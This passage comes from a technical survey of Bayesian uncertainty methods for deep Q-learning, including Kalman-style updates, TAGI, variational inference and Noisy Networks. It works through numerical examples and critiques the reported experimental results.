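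The new covariance does not depend on the target, so in the two-feature example a target of 100 would have reduced the variances exactly as much as the target of 1 did. This is correct for linear models with Gaussian noise, but it can be badly wrong for other models. Suppose Q = w², where w has mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation noise is very small. A target of 0 implies that w is close to 0, so its variance should be near 0. A target of 4 implies that w is close to either 2 or −2, so its variance should be about 4. A Kalman update leaves the variance at 1 in both cases.

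Arnaoutis, Lutters and Rosić (2026), in *Generalized Kalman Filter based Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to correct this. They start from the conditional expectation, the function of the observed reward that predicts the value with the smallest mean squared error. If this function is restricted to a straight line, its slope is the Kalman gain, and the update is the standard Kalman update. The framework also allows curved functions, such as polynomials or neural networks. A second function estimates the covariance from the observed reward, so the remaining uncertainty can depend on that reward. The algorithm rescales its representation of the weights to match the estimated covariance.

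That representation is no longer just a mean and a covariance. Arnaoutis and colleagues use either an ensemble, which is a set of sampled weight vectors that the filter updates together, or a polynomial chaos expansion, which writes each uncertain weight as a polynomial in standard random variables. With six weights and second-order polynomials, the expansion needs 28 coefficients per weight and ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of 1,000. But the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of weights. The 10,504 weights of KOVA's maze network would need about 55 million coefficients each, so the approach does not extend to deep networks in this form. (Langevinized KTD, another relative of the Kalman approach, also relies on samples.)

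The test problems are very small, and their value functions are linear in the weights. The first is a mass on a spring with damping, for which the exact answer is known. With a three-weight state-value function, the Kalman method converged faster and more smoothly than ordinary temporal-difference learning with a fixed learning rate of 0.1. The version for action values has six weights. The second problem is to reduce heat flow in a fluid-filled cavity by making each of ten wall segments hotter or cooler. It uses a fluid dynamics simulation and 11 weights, but has only one state and a discount factor of 0, so it is a bandit problem with no bootstrapping. Both methods found equally good solutions, but the Kalman method needed no hand-tuned learning rate.

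These tests could reveal little benefit from the new covariance estimate. Arnaoutis and colleagues checked it on linear problems with Gaussian priors, where the ordinary Kalman covariance is already right and the correction should change nothing. The two estimates roughly agreed, but with 1,000 samples the new one underestimated the covariance, and numerical errors accumulated as the variances approached zero. The agents that learned action values explored epsilon-greedily, although the paper describes how to use Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds instead.

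The filter was also overconfident in the spring problem. It assumed that the right weights were fixed, but the agent learned from a policy that included random actions, so the values being tracked changed as exploration declined. The posterior did not always include the true weight. In the cavity problem, evolution noise was added only to the weights whose features were active in the current step. This kept the variance from collapsing to zero without inflating the uncertainty about wall segments that the step had not involved, which avoids the wind-up that proportional noise can cause. It also made the estimated value less accurate, because the true value in that problem did not change.

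## Passing means and variances through the layers without gradients

Tractable approximate Gaussian inference (TAGI) stores a mean and a variance for each weight but no covariances. For the 2013 DQN, that is about 1.36 million numbers. Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri developed the method for regression and image classification in *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), and two of them adapted it to Q-learning a year later.

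TAGI also computes the variance of an output differently from KOVA, whose extended Kalman filter linearises the whole network in one step around the mean weights. TAGI works through the network one layer at a time and treats every quantity in each layer, including the hidden units, as a Gaussian random variable. A backward pass then updates these variables with the same conditioning rule as a Kalman filter.

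### Exact moments for a product

Each layer multiplies the activations from the layer below by weights, adds up the products and a bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Suppose that a weight W has mean w and variance v, that an activation A has mean a and variance u, and that the two are independent. Their product has

E[WA] = w·a

Var(WA) = v·u + v·a² + u·w²

Multiplying a weight with mean 0.5 and variance 0.04 by an activation with mean 2 and variance 0.25 gives a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.0625 = 0.2325. Both formulas are exact. Linearising the product would omit the term v·u = 0.01 and give a variance of 0.2225. The difference is small here, but in the earlier example of Q = w₁·w₂ with zero means, v·u is the whole variance.

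Even with the right variance, that small network can't learn. When both means are 0, neither weight covaries with the product, so a target gives no information about which way to move the weights. Goulet and colleagues draw the initial means at random because means of zero harm learning.

The product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. It has a sharper peak and heavier tails. TAGI replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. This approximation is crude for a single product but improves quickly as a unit sums more of them. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 3 for a Gaussian, 9 for the product of two independent standard Gaussians, and 3.06 for the sum of 100 independent products of this kind.

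TAGI computes the variance of the sum by adding the variances of its terms, which is correct only if the terms are uncorrelated. Hidden units in the same layer share inputs, so their errors can be correlated. If two units both copy an uncertain input with variance 0.04 and the output subtracts one from the other, the true output variance is 0, but TAGI gives 0.08. Goulet and colleagues found this problem in a network that had learned the function x³. When they made the input uncertain, the output variance was wrong with a diagonal covariance for the hidden units and nearly correct with a full covariance.

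### A ReLU near zero

The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. TAGI replaces the function with its tangent at the input's mean, so the output variance is the input variance times the square of the tangent's slope. A ReLU has slope 1 above zero and slope 0 below it, so TAGI passes on all of the variance if the mean is positive and none if it is negative.

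When the input to a ReLU has variance 1 and a mean just below zero, almost half of its probability lies above zero. The true output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34, but TAGI gives 0 for both. If the input mean rises to just above zero, the true values hardly change, but TAGI's variance jumps to 1. The approximation is good further from the ReLU's bend at zero. At an input mean of 2, the true variance is 0.96 and TAGI's is 1.

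When a unit's mean input is below zero, TAGI treats its output as exactly 0, so the product with any outgoing weight is also exactly 0, however uncertain that weight is. The variance of the action value therefore leaves out the uncertainty about whether the unit should be active and what it would contribute if it were. For units just above zero, TAGI makes the opposite error and overstates the variance, so the total can be too low or too high.

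Goulet and colleagues chose the tangent because it needs very little computation, but they acknowledge that it can be a poor approximation when the function curves over the likely range of inputs. A ReLU doesn't require this approximation, because the exact mean and variance of a rectified Gaussian have closed forms. Nguyen and Goulet kept the linearisation when they extended TAGI to convolutional networks in *Analytically Tractable Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), and again in their papers on Q-learning and continuous actions, so all the reinforcement learning results below depend on it.

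### The backward pass

When a target arrives, TAGI updates the output first and then works back towards the input:

1. The output unit Z has a mean and a variance from the forward pass. Its mean moves towards the target by the fraction Var(Z)/(Var(Z) + σ²) of the gap, where σ² is the observation noise, and its variance falls by the same fraction.
2. For each weight or hidden unit X that feeds into Z, TAGI computes a gain J = Cov(X, Z)/Var(Z).
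3. The mean of X changes by J times the change in the mean of Z. Its variance changes by J² times the change in the variance of Z.
4. The updated hidden units now take the role of Z, and the procedure repeats for the layer below. If a unit feeds into several others, their contributions add up.

This is the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, a recursion from 1965 that engineers use to revise earlier estimates of a changing system using later measurements. In TAGI, layers replace the time steps. The method needs covariances only between neighbouring layers, and the computation grows linearly with the number of weights.

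For the product above, the covariances are Cov(W, WA) = v·a and Cov(A, WA) = u·w. Suppose this product is the network's output, the observation noise also has variance 0.2325, and the target is 2. The output's mean moves halfway to the target, from 1 to 1.5, and its variance halves. The gain for the weight is 0.08/0.2325, or about 0.34, so its mean rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and its variance falls from 0.04 to 0.026. The gain for the activation is about 0.54, so its mean rises from 2 to 2.27 and its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.216. The layer below uses these two changes in the activation for its own update.

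TAGI needs no backpropagation library, but its updates are closer to gradient steps than this description suggests. For a single transition, one can multiply out the gains from the output down to any weight. The change in that weight's mean is

v · g · δ/S

where v is the weight's variance, g is the gradient with respect to that weight, and δ and S are the TD error and the innovation variance, as in the Kalman filter. A Kalman filter with a diagonal covariance has the same formula for the mean. TAGI arrives at a different S, because it includes the v·u terms and leaves out the covariances between hidden units. It also reduces the variances by a different amount when a weight affects the output along several paths. The formula shows that a unit with an input mean below zero receives no correction, just as in ordinary training, because the gradient through it is zero.

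### The cost of a diagonal covariance

After the first target in the two-feature example, TAGI gives the weights the same means and variances as the Kalman filter, but it doesn't store their covariance of −1/3. Both action values therefore have variance 4/3, whereas the Kalman filter gives 2/3 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1).

The error grows if the agent keeps returning to the same input. After 100 targets at (1, 1), the correct variances are about 0.01 for the observed value and 2 for the unobserved one. A diagonal covariance gives about 0.02 for both, so the agent treats the unobserved value as almost known. An exploration rule that depends on these variances would give the agent little reason to try the second action. In a DQN, where each action has its own output weights, the same error occurs between different states, and between actions through the hidden layers they share.

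Goulet and colleagues defend the diagonal covariance by arguing that correlations fade in wide layers. In their example, observing the sum of many independent variables creates a correlation between any two of them, but this correlation is almost zero once there are more than about 100 variables. They also trained small networks with full covariance matrices on 20 data points. With five hidden units per layer they found large correlations, and with 50 only a small fraction of the pairs had any. They cite earlier work on both sides, including David MacKay's 1992 warning that diagonal approximations fail because the weights are strongly correlated, and a 2020 study that found no significant difference between diagonal and full covariances in deep networks.

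Weak correlations can still matter when there are many of them. Suppose the value is the sum of 100 independent weights, each with variance 1, and the agent observes one target with a noise variance of 1. After the update, the correlation between any two weights is only −0.01. But the 9,900 off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix add up to about −98, which cancels nearly all of the weights' own variance and leaves the sum with a variance of 0.99. A diagonal covariance omits these entries and gives 99. After 100 such targets, the diagonal method gives the observed value a variance of about 37, while the correct variance is 0.01. For an input that reverses the sign of half the features, the correct variance is still 100, but the diagonal method again gives 37. Wide layers therefore slow the loss of uncertainty at unvisited inputs but do not prevent it.

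When TAGI was fitted to the 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, its confidence band also did not widen properly outside the range of the data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers use as a reference, did produce the widening. Goulet and colleagues attribute the problem to TAGI's single Gaussian, which describes only one of several quite different sets of weights that can fit the data equally well and disagree elsewhere. An agent that explores by uncertainty depends on this widening in states it has not seen.

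TAGI still made accurate predictions. It roughly matched two established Bayesian methods on nine small regression datasets. With two hidden layers of 800 units, it misclassified 1.5% of handwritten digits, about the same as networks trained by backpropagation.

### TAGI-DQN line by line

Nguyen and Goulet (2021), in *Analytically Tractable Bayesian Deep Q-Learning*, made few changes to the DQN algorithm beyond replacing gradient descent. At each step, their agent does the following:

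1. It runs the forward pass for the current state, which gives a mean and a variance for each action value.
2. It draws one value per action from these Gaussians and takes the action with the highest draw.
3. It stores the transition in the replay buffer and draws a random batch of past transitions.
4. For each transition in the batch, it draws new action values in the next state s′ and picks the action a′ with the highest draw.
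5. It computes a target with mean r + γμ(s′, a′) and variance γ²Var(s′, a′) + σ², where μ and Var come from the forward pass.
6. It updates the weights with TAGI's backward pass.

The draws in the second step replace epsilon-greedy exploration. They use the variance of the action value without the observation noise, so the agent acts less randomly as the weights' variances shrink. The agent makes new draws at every time step instead of keeping one sampled value function for a whole episode.

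The fourth and fifth steps choose the next action and estimate its value separately. Suppose the next state has two actions whose values have means 5 and 4, each with variance 1. DQN always uses the higher estimate, 5, in its target. TAGI-DQN picks the first action about 76% of the time and the second about 24%, and uses the mean of whichever it picks, so the value in its target averages 4.76. Its early targets are therefore a little lower than DQN's, and the average approaches 5 as the variances fall.

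With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and σ = 2, the target for the first action has mean 5.95 and variance 0.98 + 4 = 4.98. The 0.98 comes from the variance of the next state's value, a term that KOVA omits. Including it means that a target based on an uncertain estimate changes the weights less. TAGI-DQN has no target network, so it computes its targets with the same weights it is updating.

Nguyen and Goulet interpret σ as the standard deviation of the returns, which they assume is the same in all states. Under this interpretation, σ represents the randomness of the environment, which should not change during training. But the agent multiplies σ by 0.9999 at regular intervals until it falls from 2 to 0.3. In their earlier work on images, Nguyen and Goulet had found that a decaying σ improved accuracy. A large σ gives more weight to the prior early in training, and this effect fades as σ falls.

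The schedule controls learning speed. If an action value has variance 1 and the next state's value is certain, one target moves the estimate 20% of the way to the target when σ = 2 and 92% when σ = 0.3. A target at the end of the schedule has about 44 times the precision of one at the start. The higher precision helps the agent follow changing values, but it also makes the weights' variances fall faster. The updates include no evolution noise, so nothing makes those variances grow again.

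For Atari, Nguyen and Goulet used a version without a replay buffer. The agent plays 128 steps, estimates the value of the state it has reached, and then works backward through the rewards. At each step, it discounts the target, adds the reward, multiplies the variance by γ² and adds σ². At the first step, the variance includes about 46σ², so targets for early steps have much less influence than those near the end.

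The Atari agent also rescales the targets by subtracting the average return over the latest 128 steps and dividing by the standard deviation of those returns. The network therefore learns how good an action is relative to recent play, on a scale that shifts from one window to the next, so its variances don't directly measure uncertainty about the game's score.

### Results against backpropagation

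On two standard control tasks, lunar lander and cart pole, TAGI-DQN learned faster and more steadily than a DQN trained by backpropagation. In lunar lander, the agent must land a spacecraft, and in cart pole, it must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. Each agent was trained three times, for one million steps each time. The table gives the average reward over the last 100 episodes.

| Method | Lunar lander | Cart pole |
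|---|---|---|
| TAGI | 277.6 ± 6.3 | 199.2 ± 1.3 |
| Backpropagation | 166.7 ± 103.6 | 130.3 ± 16.9 |

The cart pole result is clearer than the lunar lander result. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, backpropagation's average in lunar lander has a standard error of about 60, and the gap of 111 is less than twice that. TAGI's spread is narrow in both tasks, but three runs are limited evidence of stability.

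TAGI beat the published Atari results of n-step Q-learning, a variant of DQN that uses several rewards per target, on Breakout, Pong and Qbert. It did worse on Beam Rider and Space Invaders. Nguyen and Goulet again ran each game three times. Researchers often use these five games to tune settings for the whole Atari collection. None of the five is known mainly for difficult exploration, as Montezuma's Revenge is.

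Training took about 13 hours per Atari game on one graphics card. On the control tasks, where both methods ran on ordinary processors, TAGI was about three times slower than backpropagation. Nguyen and Goulet attribute this to their software, which was not yet optimised and could not use the standard deep learning libraries.

Nguyen and Goulet regard TAGI's smaller number of hyperparameters as one of its main advantages. They list six for TAGI and 11 for backpropagation on the control tasks, and seven against 14 on Atari. These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because three of the 11 are internal settings of the Adam optimiser, which practitioners often leave at their defaults, and seven of the 14 describe a single exploration schedule. TAGI's list also leaves out the initial variances of the weights, which affect both how fast it learns and how much it explores. On the other hand,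 Nguyen and Goulet used the same noise schedule for every task and did not search for the best values.

The comparison does not establish why TAGI did better on the tasks where it did. On the control tasks, TAGI explored by sampling and used batches of 10 without a target network, while the baseline agent explored epsilon-greedily and used batches of 32 with a target network. For Atari, the baseline scores came from a 2016 paper by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, whose agent collected five steps per update, while TAGI's collected 128. Both agents used the same network architecture, but they differed in exploration, batch size and the scaling of returns. Running TAGI with epsilon-greedy exploration would have separated the effect of the learning rule from the effect of sampling actions.

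Nguyen and Goulet did not compare the predicted variances with the actual errors in the action values. A high score is only indirect evidence that the variances are accurate, since an agent can explore well enough with variances that are far from correct. Their image classification study did test the predicted uncertainty, using the expected calibration error (the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy) on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. The calibration error was 0.143 for TAGI and 0.082 for backpropagation with the same large network, although the two made about the same number of mistakes. With half as many filters in the network, it fell to 0.046 for TAGI. Nguyen and Goulet attribute the 0.143 partly to using the same observation noise for every input.

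### Continuous actions and later versions

DQN chooses an action by comparing the network's outputs for every possible action, which is impossible when actions are continuous quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints. Policy-based algorithms usually train a second network by gradient ascent to produce the actions. *Analytically Tractable Hidden-States Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Goulet, 2022) replaces the gradient ascent with another round of Gaussian conditioning. The derivative of the action value with respect to the action is zero at the best action, so the method treats a zero derivative as an observation and updates the action accordingly. The policy network then learns from the updated action.

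A derivative of zero can also mark the worst action, so the method uses the sign of the derivative to choose the direction of each step. The estimated covariance between the action and the derivative can be wrong. In a test on the curve x³ − 3x, which has a local maximum at −1, the search failed when it started from 1.9. TAGI gave the covariance the wrong sign there, and the estimate moved past 2.

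Nguyen and Goulet compared the full algorithm with four policy-gradient algorithms on two simulated robots, a running half-cheetah and an inverted pendulum. One of the four, A2C, is a simple actor-critic method. The table gives average rewards over the last 100 episodes, from five runs of two million steps.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| TAGI | 1934 ± 131 | 983 ± 30 |
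| PPO | 1649 ± 48 | 887 ± 42 |
| TRPO | 1519 ± 478 | 756 ± 346 |
| A2C | 722 ± 331 | 467 ± 34 |
| ACKTR | 700 ± 151 | 996 ± 6 |

PPO learned faster at first, but TAGI finished ahead of it on both tasks, and only ACKTR matched TAGI on the pendulum. Nguyen and Goulet's 2021 preprint of the same paper lists seven hyperparameters for TAGI and 14 for PPO. However, they tuned TAGI's settings experimentally for these two tasks and left the other algorithms at the defaults of a public code library.

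These results provide little evidence about whether uncertainty in the action values improves exploration, because the agent samples its actions from the policy network's Gaussian. The variance of the action value affects the targets, as in TAGI-DQN, but does not directly affect which action the agent tries next.

Most of the later development has gone into software. *py/cuTAGI* (Nguyen, Goulet and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library with its own code for graphics cards, which they report runs at competitive speed. The library can also estimate a different observation noise for each input, which removes the restriction they had blamed for TAGI's poor calibration on photographs. They leave better ways to represent the covariance to future work. An earlier version already offered a full covariance for the hidden units, which addresses uncertain inputs but does not restore the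 covariances between weights.

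## Learning the Gaussian by gradient descent

Kalman filters and TAGI update the Gaussian with explicit formulas. Variational inference instead defines a loss that depends on the means and variances of the weights, and gradient descent minimises it. With a diagonal covariance, a Q-network trained this way stores two numbers per weight, as TAGI does, and runs on standard deep learning software. Most attempts to use variational inference for Q-learning date from 2016 to 2021.

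### The evidence lower bound

Let q be a Gaussian with a mean m and a variance v for each weight and no covariances. Variational inference looks for the q that is closest to the true posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log q(θ) − log p(θ) ]

E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The divergence from the posterior is not directly computable, because it involves the evidence, p(data), which is the probability of the data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. But Bayes' rule gives

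log p(data) = E_q[ log p(data | θ) ] − KL(q ‖ prior) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left side does not depend on q, and the last term is never negative. The first two terms on the right therefore form a lower bound on the log evidence, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Raising the ELBO reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount.

If the targets have Gaussian noise of variance σ², maximising the bound is the same as minimising this Q-learning loss:

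L = (1/2σ²) · E_q[ sum of (y − Q(s, a; θ))² ] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the usual squared TD error, averaged over draws of the weights. For a prior with mean 0 and variance λ, the second term is

KL(q ‖ prior) = ½ · sum over weights of ( m²/λ + v/λ − 1 − ln(v/λ) )

The m² part is an L2 penalty. The v part is smallest when v equals the prior variance, and it grows without limit as v approaches zero. Random variation in the weights usually increases the squared error, which pushes the variances toward zero, and the v part stops them from collapsing.

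### Bayes by Backprop

For a neural network, the average over q has no closed form. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, estimate its gradient from random draws. They call the method Bayes by Backprop, and it builds on earlier variational work by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp (1993) and by Alex Graves (2011). It writes each random weight as w = m + τz, where τ is the weight's standard deviation and z is a draw from a standard Gaussian. This is the reparameterisation trick. The distribution of z does not depend on m or τ, so backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with both. With a Gaussian prior, one update goes as follows:

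1. Draw a z for each weight and set w = m + τz.
2. Run the network with these weights and backpropagate the squared-error term. This gives a gradient G for each weight, as in ordinary training.
3. The gradient for the mean is G + m/λ.
4. The gradient for the standard deviation is Gz + τ/λ − 1/τ.
5. Move m and τ a small step against their gradients.

In practice, the method trains a parameter ρ and sets τ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which keeps τ positive.

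In the two-feature example, the prior variances are 1, the observation noise is 1 and the target at (1, 1) is 1. If the first draw gives w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −0.3, the prediction is 0.5, which is 0.5 too low, so G = −0.5 for both weights and both means rise. The gradient for the standard deviation is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 for w₁ and −0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.15 for w₂, so this draw widens the distribution of w₁ and narrows that of w₂. The gradient from a single draw is noisy, but averaged over all draws it is +1 for both standard deviations, so both distributions narrow.

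The KL term should count once for the whole dataset. If training divides the data into M batches, each batch can take 1/M of the term. Blundell and colleagues got good results by putting most of the term on the first few batches of each pass through the data. In Q-learning the dataset is a replay buffer that keeps growing, so the programmer has to decide how heavily to weight the KL term against each batch. That weight determines how far the variances shrink.

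The choice of prior also affects accuracy. On the MNIST digits, Bayes by Backprop with a Gaussian prior misclassified 1.8 to 2.0% of the test images, no better than ordinary training. With a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian as the prior, the error fell to between 1.3 and 1.4%, about the same as with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The Q-learning methods below use a single Gaussian or a flat prior.

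### The best diagonal Gaussian

In the two-feature example, if each weight has standard deviation τ, the average gradient of the squared error is τ, and the KL term adds τ − 1/τ. The loss is at its minimum when these sum to zero, which gives τ² = 1/2. Both means are then 1/3, as in the exact posterior, but the value has variance 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 at both inputs. The table compares the methods after one target at (1, 1).

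| Method | Variance of each weight | Variance of value at (1, 1) | Variance of value at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| TAGI | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Best diagonal Gaussian under the variational loss | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The variational estimate is 50% too high for the action the agent has tried and 50% too low for the one it hasn't.

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) analyses the general case of a Gaussian posterior with correlations. The best diagonal Gaussian has the correct means, and each of its variances is 1 divided by the corresponding diagonal entry of the posterior's precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix). This is the variance the weight would have if all the other weights were known exactly. In the example, the precision matrix has 2 on its diagonal, which gives 1/2. The exact variance of w₁ is larger because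 an opposite error in w₂ can offset an error in w₁. Margossian and Saul prove that the diagonal Gaussian's variances are never too large, and that at least one is too small whenever the posterior has correlations.

This explains the overconfidence about untried actions. In a linear model, each observation adds x²/σ² to the precision of a weight, where x is the weight's own feature, regardless of what the observation reveals about the other weights. For an input in a direction that the data have not covered, such as (1, −1), the exact variance of the value is still the prior variance, but the variational variance has fallen because the weights have gained precision from observations at other inputs.

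The loss rises steeply if q puts probability where the posterior has little, so q has to fit inside the narrow ridge of weights that explain the data. A diagonal Gaussian cannot tilt to follow the ridge, so it shrinks in every direction.

Extra width makes this worse. In the earlier example of a sum of 100 weights, the exact variance after 100 targets is still 100 for an input that reverses half the signs. TAGI gives about 37, and the variational solution gives 0.99 because every weight gains the full precision of every target. Weak correlations in wide layers therefore justify the diagonal approximation less well for the variational solution than for TAGI.

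The variances can be too small even when the loss is good. Margossian and Saul consider a Gaussian in which every pair of components has the same positive correlation c. As the number of components grows, the gap per component between the true entropy (a measure of overall spread) and the variational entropy shrinks to zero, yet every variational variance approaches 1 − c times its true value. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that a diagonal Gaussian cannot match both the variances and the diagonal precisions of a correlated posterior, so changing the objective would not remove this conflict.

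The variational loss has one advantage over a Kalman filter, because the variances it produces can depend on the target values. In the earlier example of Q = w² with very little noise, a target of 0 correctly leads to a variance near zero, whereas the Kalman update leaves it at 1. With a target of 4, the posterior has peaks at 2 and −2 and a variance of about 4, but the variational Gaussian settles on one peak with a variance near zero, since covering both would place probability in the empty region between them.

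### From mushrooms to film bookings

Blundell and colleagues tested Bayes by Backprop on a bandit problem in which the agent sees a mushroom's features and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one gives −35 or 5 with equal probability, an average of −15. Declining gives 0. A greedy network ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. The Bayesian agent ate some mushrooms and declined others from the start, and quickly learned to choose almost perfectly. It had lower regret (reward lost relative to perfect choices) than epsilon-greedy agents with ε of 0, 1% and 5%. The researchers knew that variational methods underestimate uncertainty, but they did not see the agent converge prematurely. This is an easy test, however, because each reward arrives immediately and each mushroom gives the agent a new chance to learn.

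In *Variational Deep Q Network*, Tang and Kucukelbir (2017) moved to problems with delayed rewards. Their loss is the expected squared TD error minus a constant times the entropy of q. This is the variational loss with a flat prior, which treats all weights as equally plausible in advance. The constant equals twice the observation noise variance. The agent draws new weights at every time step and acts greedily on them. It also draws weights for its targets from an older copy of q.

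The main test of Variational DQN is a chain of N states. The agent starts next to the left end, which gives a reward of 0.001 per step, while the far right end gives 1. Each episode lasts N + 9 steps, so the agent has to move right almost without interruption to benefit from the larger reward. The baselines were DQN with ε = 0.1 and Noisy Networks, described below. All three methods solved chains of up to 10 states. At 50 states and above, DQN made hardly any progress, and Noisy Networks learned slowly and unsteadily. At 100 and above, neither made progress. Variational DQN needed at most 500 episodes on average for chains of up to 70 states, and it still found the best policy at 128. On the simpler task of balancing a pole, it improved faster than DQN at first but took longer to converge.

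The chain is easier than Deep Sea in one respect. The same action leads right in every state, so the agent can reach the end if its network happens to give that action the highest value.

The algorithm also departs from Bayesian inference in a way that favours exploration. As written, it applies the whole entropy term to every batch of 64 transitions, so the variances settle at roughly the level that 64 transitions would justify, even if the agent has stored thousands. With a flat prior, nothing limits the variance of a weight that has no effect on the observed values. Tang and Kucukelbir's results show that persistent weight noise helps on long chains, but they are weaker evidence that the noise matches the agent's uncertainty.

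*BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied Bayes by Backprop to a dialogue agent that helps users book film tickets. The agent chooses among 39 kinds of utterance, such as asking for a date or naming a cinema. The reward is 40 for a successful booking, −10 for a failure and −1 for each turn. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0, and all the means start at 0. Starting them there would block learning in TAGI, but here each draw gives non-zero weights, which produce a usable gradient.

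Lipton and colleagues compared targets computed with weights drawn from the older copy of q to targets computed with only its means, which removes a source of noise. The agents trained on simulated users, first with a fixed set of topics and then with a set that grew during training. The table gives success rates over 10,000 simulated dialogues, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Fixed topics | Growing topics |
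|---|---|---|
| BBQ-network, targets from mean weights | 50.3% | 68.5% |
| BBQ-network, targets from sampled weights | 48.8% | 67.2% |
| DQN with a curiosity bonus | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| DQN, epsilon-greedy | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| DQN with ten bootstrapped heads | 25.2% | 31.7% |

The curiosity bonus rewards transitions that change the agent's model of the environment, and the bootstrapped heads are separate outputs trained on random subsets of the data. The comparison was reasonably fair to the baselines, because Lipton and colleagues tuned the shared settings on DQN and gave the DQN agents dropout to offset the regularising effect of the Bayesian loss. They also recruited real users from their own institution, and in 398 conversations with these users the BBQ-network also did significantly better than DQN, both on the fixed set of topics and after the set had grown.

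None of the agents booked a ticket unless the replay buffer already held some successful dialogues. Lipton and colleagues supplied 100 dialogues from a simple rule-based agent that succeeded 18% of the time. Uncertainty about the weights helped the agent improve once it had examples of success, but did not lead it to a first success without them.

### Noise without a posterior

*Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar et al., 2017) uses the same formula for a random weight, w = m + τz, but drops the KL term and learns m and τ by minimising only the expected squared TD error. The agent draws new noise before each action and acts greedily, with no epsilon-greedy exploration. Only the fully connected layers are noisy. To save time in DQN, the method generates the noise for a whole layer from one random number per input and one per output.

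On 57 Atari games, noise raised DQN's median score from 83 to 123 and its mean from 319 to 379, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human level. The median also rose from 132 to 172 for Dueling DQN, a variant with a different network architecture, and from 80 to 94 for the actor-critic method A3C. The noisy agents kept the baselines' settings, and each result comes from three runs. Fortunato and colleagues note that noise also changes the optimisation problem, and that their experiments do not separate this effect from better exploration.

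The learned noise can shrink even when the agent has gained no new evidence. In a linear model, the expected squared error is the squared error at the mean weights plus the variance of the prediction. Every training step on an input therefore reduces the noise in the weights that input uses, and without a KL term, no term in the loss counteracts this.

Suppose a noisy network in the two-feature example trains repeatedly on a single target at (1, 1), with τ = 1 at the start and a learning rate of 0.1 on half the squared error. The average update multiplies τ by 0.9. If each of 100 steps applies this average update, τ falls to about 0.00003, and the standard deviation of the value at the untried input (1, −1) falls from 1.41 to about 0.00004. Any exploration that relies on the noise would end as the noise disappears, even though the agent has seen only one target. How fast τ falls depends on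 the learning rate, the size of the features and the number of training steps. Under the variational loss, repeated training on the same one-target dataset would leave each variance at 1/2.

In deep networks, the noise does not always shrink during training. Fortunato and colleagues tracked its average size in five Atari games. It fell in the last layer in all five, but rose in the layer before that in three, even though, as they point out, some noise-free setting always minimises the loss. The pattern also varied between games and sometimes between runs of the same game. Tang and Kucukelbir suggest that early loss of noise explains why Noisy Networks fail on long chains, but they did not report the noise levels that would confirm this.

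### Are Noisy Networks approximately Bayesian?

Aravindan and Lee (2021), in *State-Aware Variational Thompson Sampling for Deep Q-Networks*, argue that Noisy Networks perform approximate variational inference. They start from the variational loss with a standard Gaussian prior, and give the noise-free convolutional layers a fixed variance close to zero. The squared-error term is a sum over all transitions, so it grows with the data, while the KL term appears only once. They assume the KL term is negligible after millions of transitions, and dropping it leaves the loss that Noisy Networks minimise.

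Fortunato and colleagues had already rejected this reading of their method. They distinguished it from Thompson sampling because the distribution of the noisy weights need not converge to an approximate posterior. The mathematics supports them on the variance, which is what matters for exploration. The KL term contains −½ ln v for each weight, which grows without bound as v approaches zero, so it keeps the variance above zero however much data there is. In the two-feature example with n targets at (1, 1), the variational variance of each weight is 1/(n + 1), and without the KL term the best variance is zero for any n. When n is large, dropping the term barely changes the means, but it removes the information about the variance.

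Aravindan and Lee use the argument to motivate noise that depends on the state. In their method, State-Aware Noisy Exploration (SANE), a small additional network maps the current state to one standard deviation, which applies to all the noisy weights. They expected this to reduce random behaviour in states where one wrong move is fatal, such as when driving between two cars in the game Enduro. They tested two versions on 11 Atari games, eight of them chosen for containing such states. They trained each agent three times, for 25 million steps each time.

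With noise on during evaluation, the two SANE versions averaged 6.4 and 6.2 on the eight games, where 1 is human level, against 4.6 for Noisy Networks. With noise off, they averaged 4.9 and 5.5, against 4.3 for Noisy Networks and 3.3 for epsilon-greedy DQN. Scores could vary a lot between runs. In Atlantis, one SANE version scored about 265,000 with a spread of 151,000.

SANE also drops the KL term, so, as with Noisy Networks, its noise is hard to link to evidence. Its noise also varies with the state, but a posterior over one set of weights cannot have a different width in each state. The noise is better understood as a learned exploration rule. Low noise in a dangerous state may be sensible, but it reflects how harmful a mistake would be, not how much the agent knows.

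### Work from 2025 and 2026

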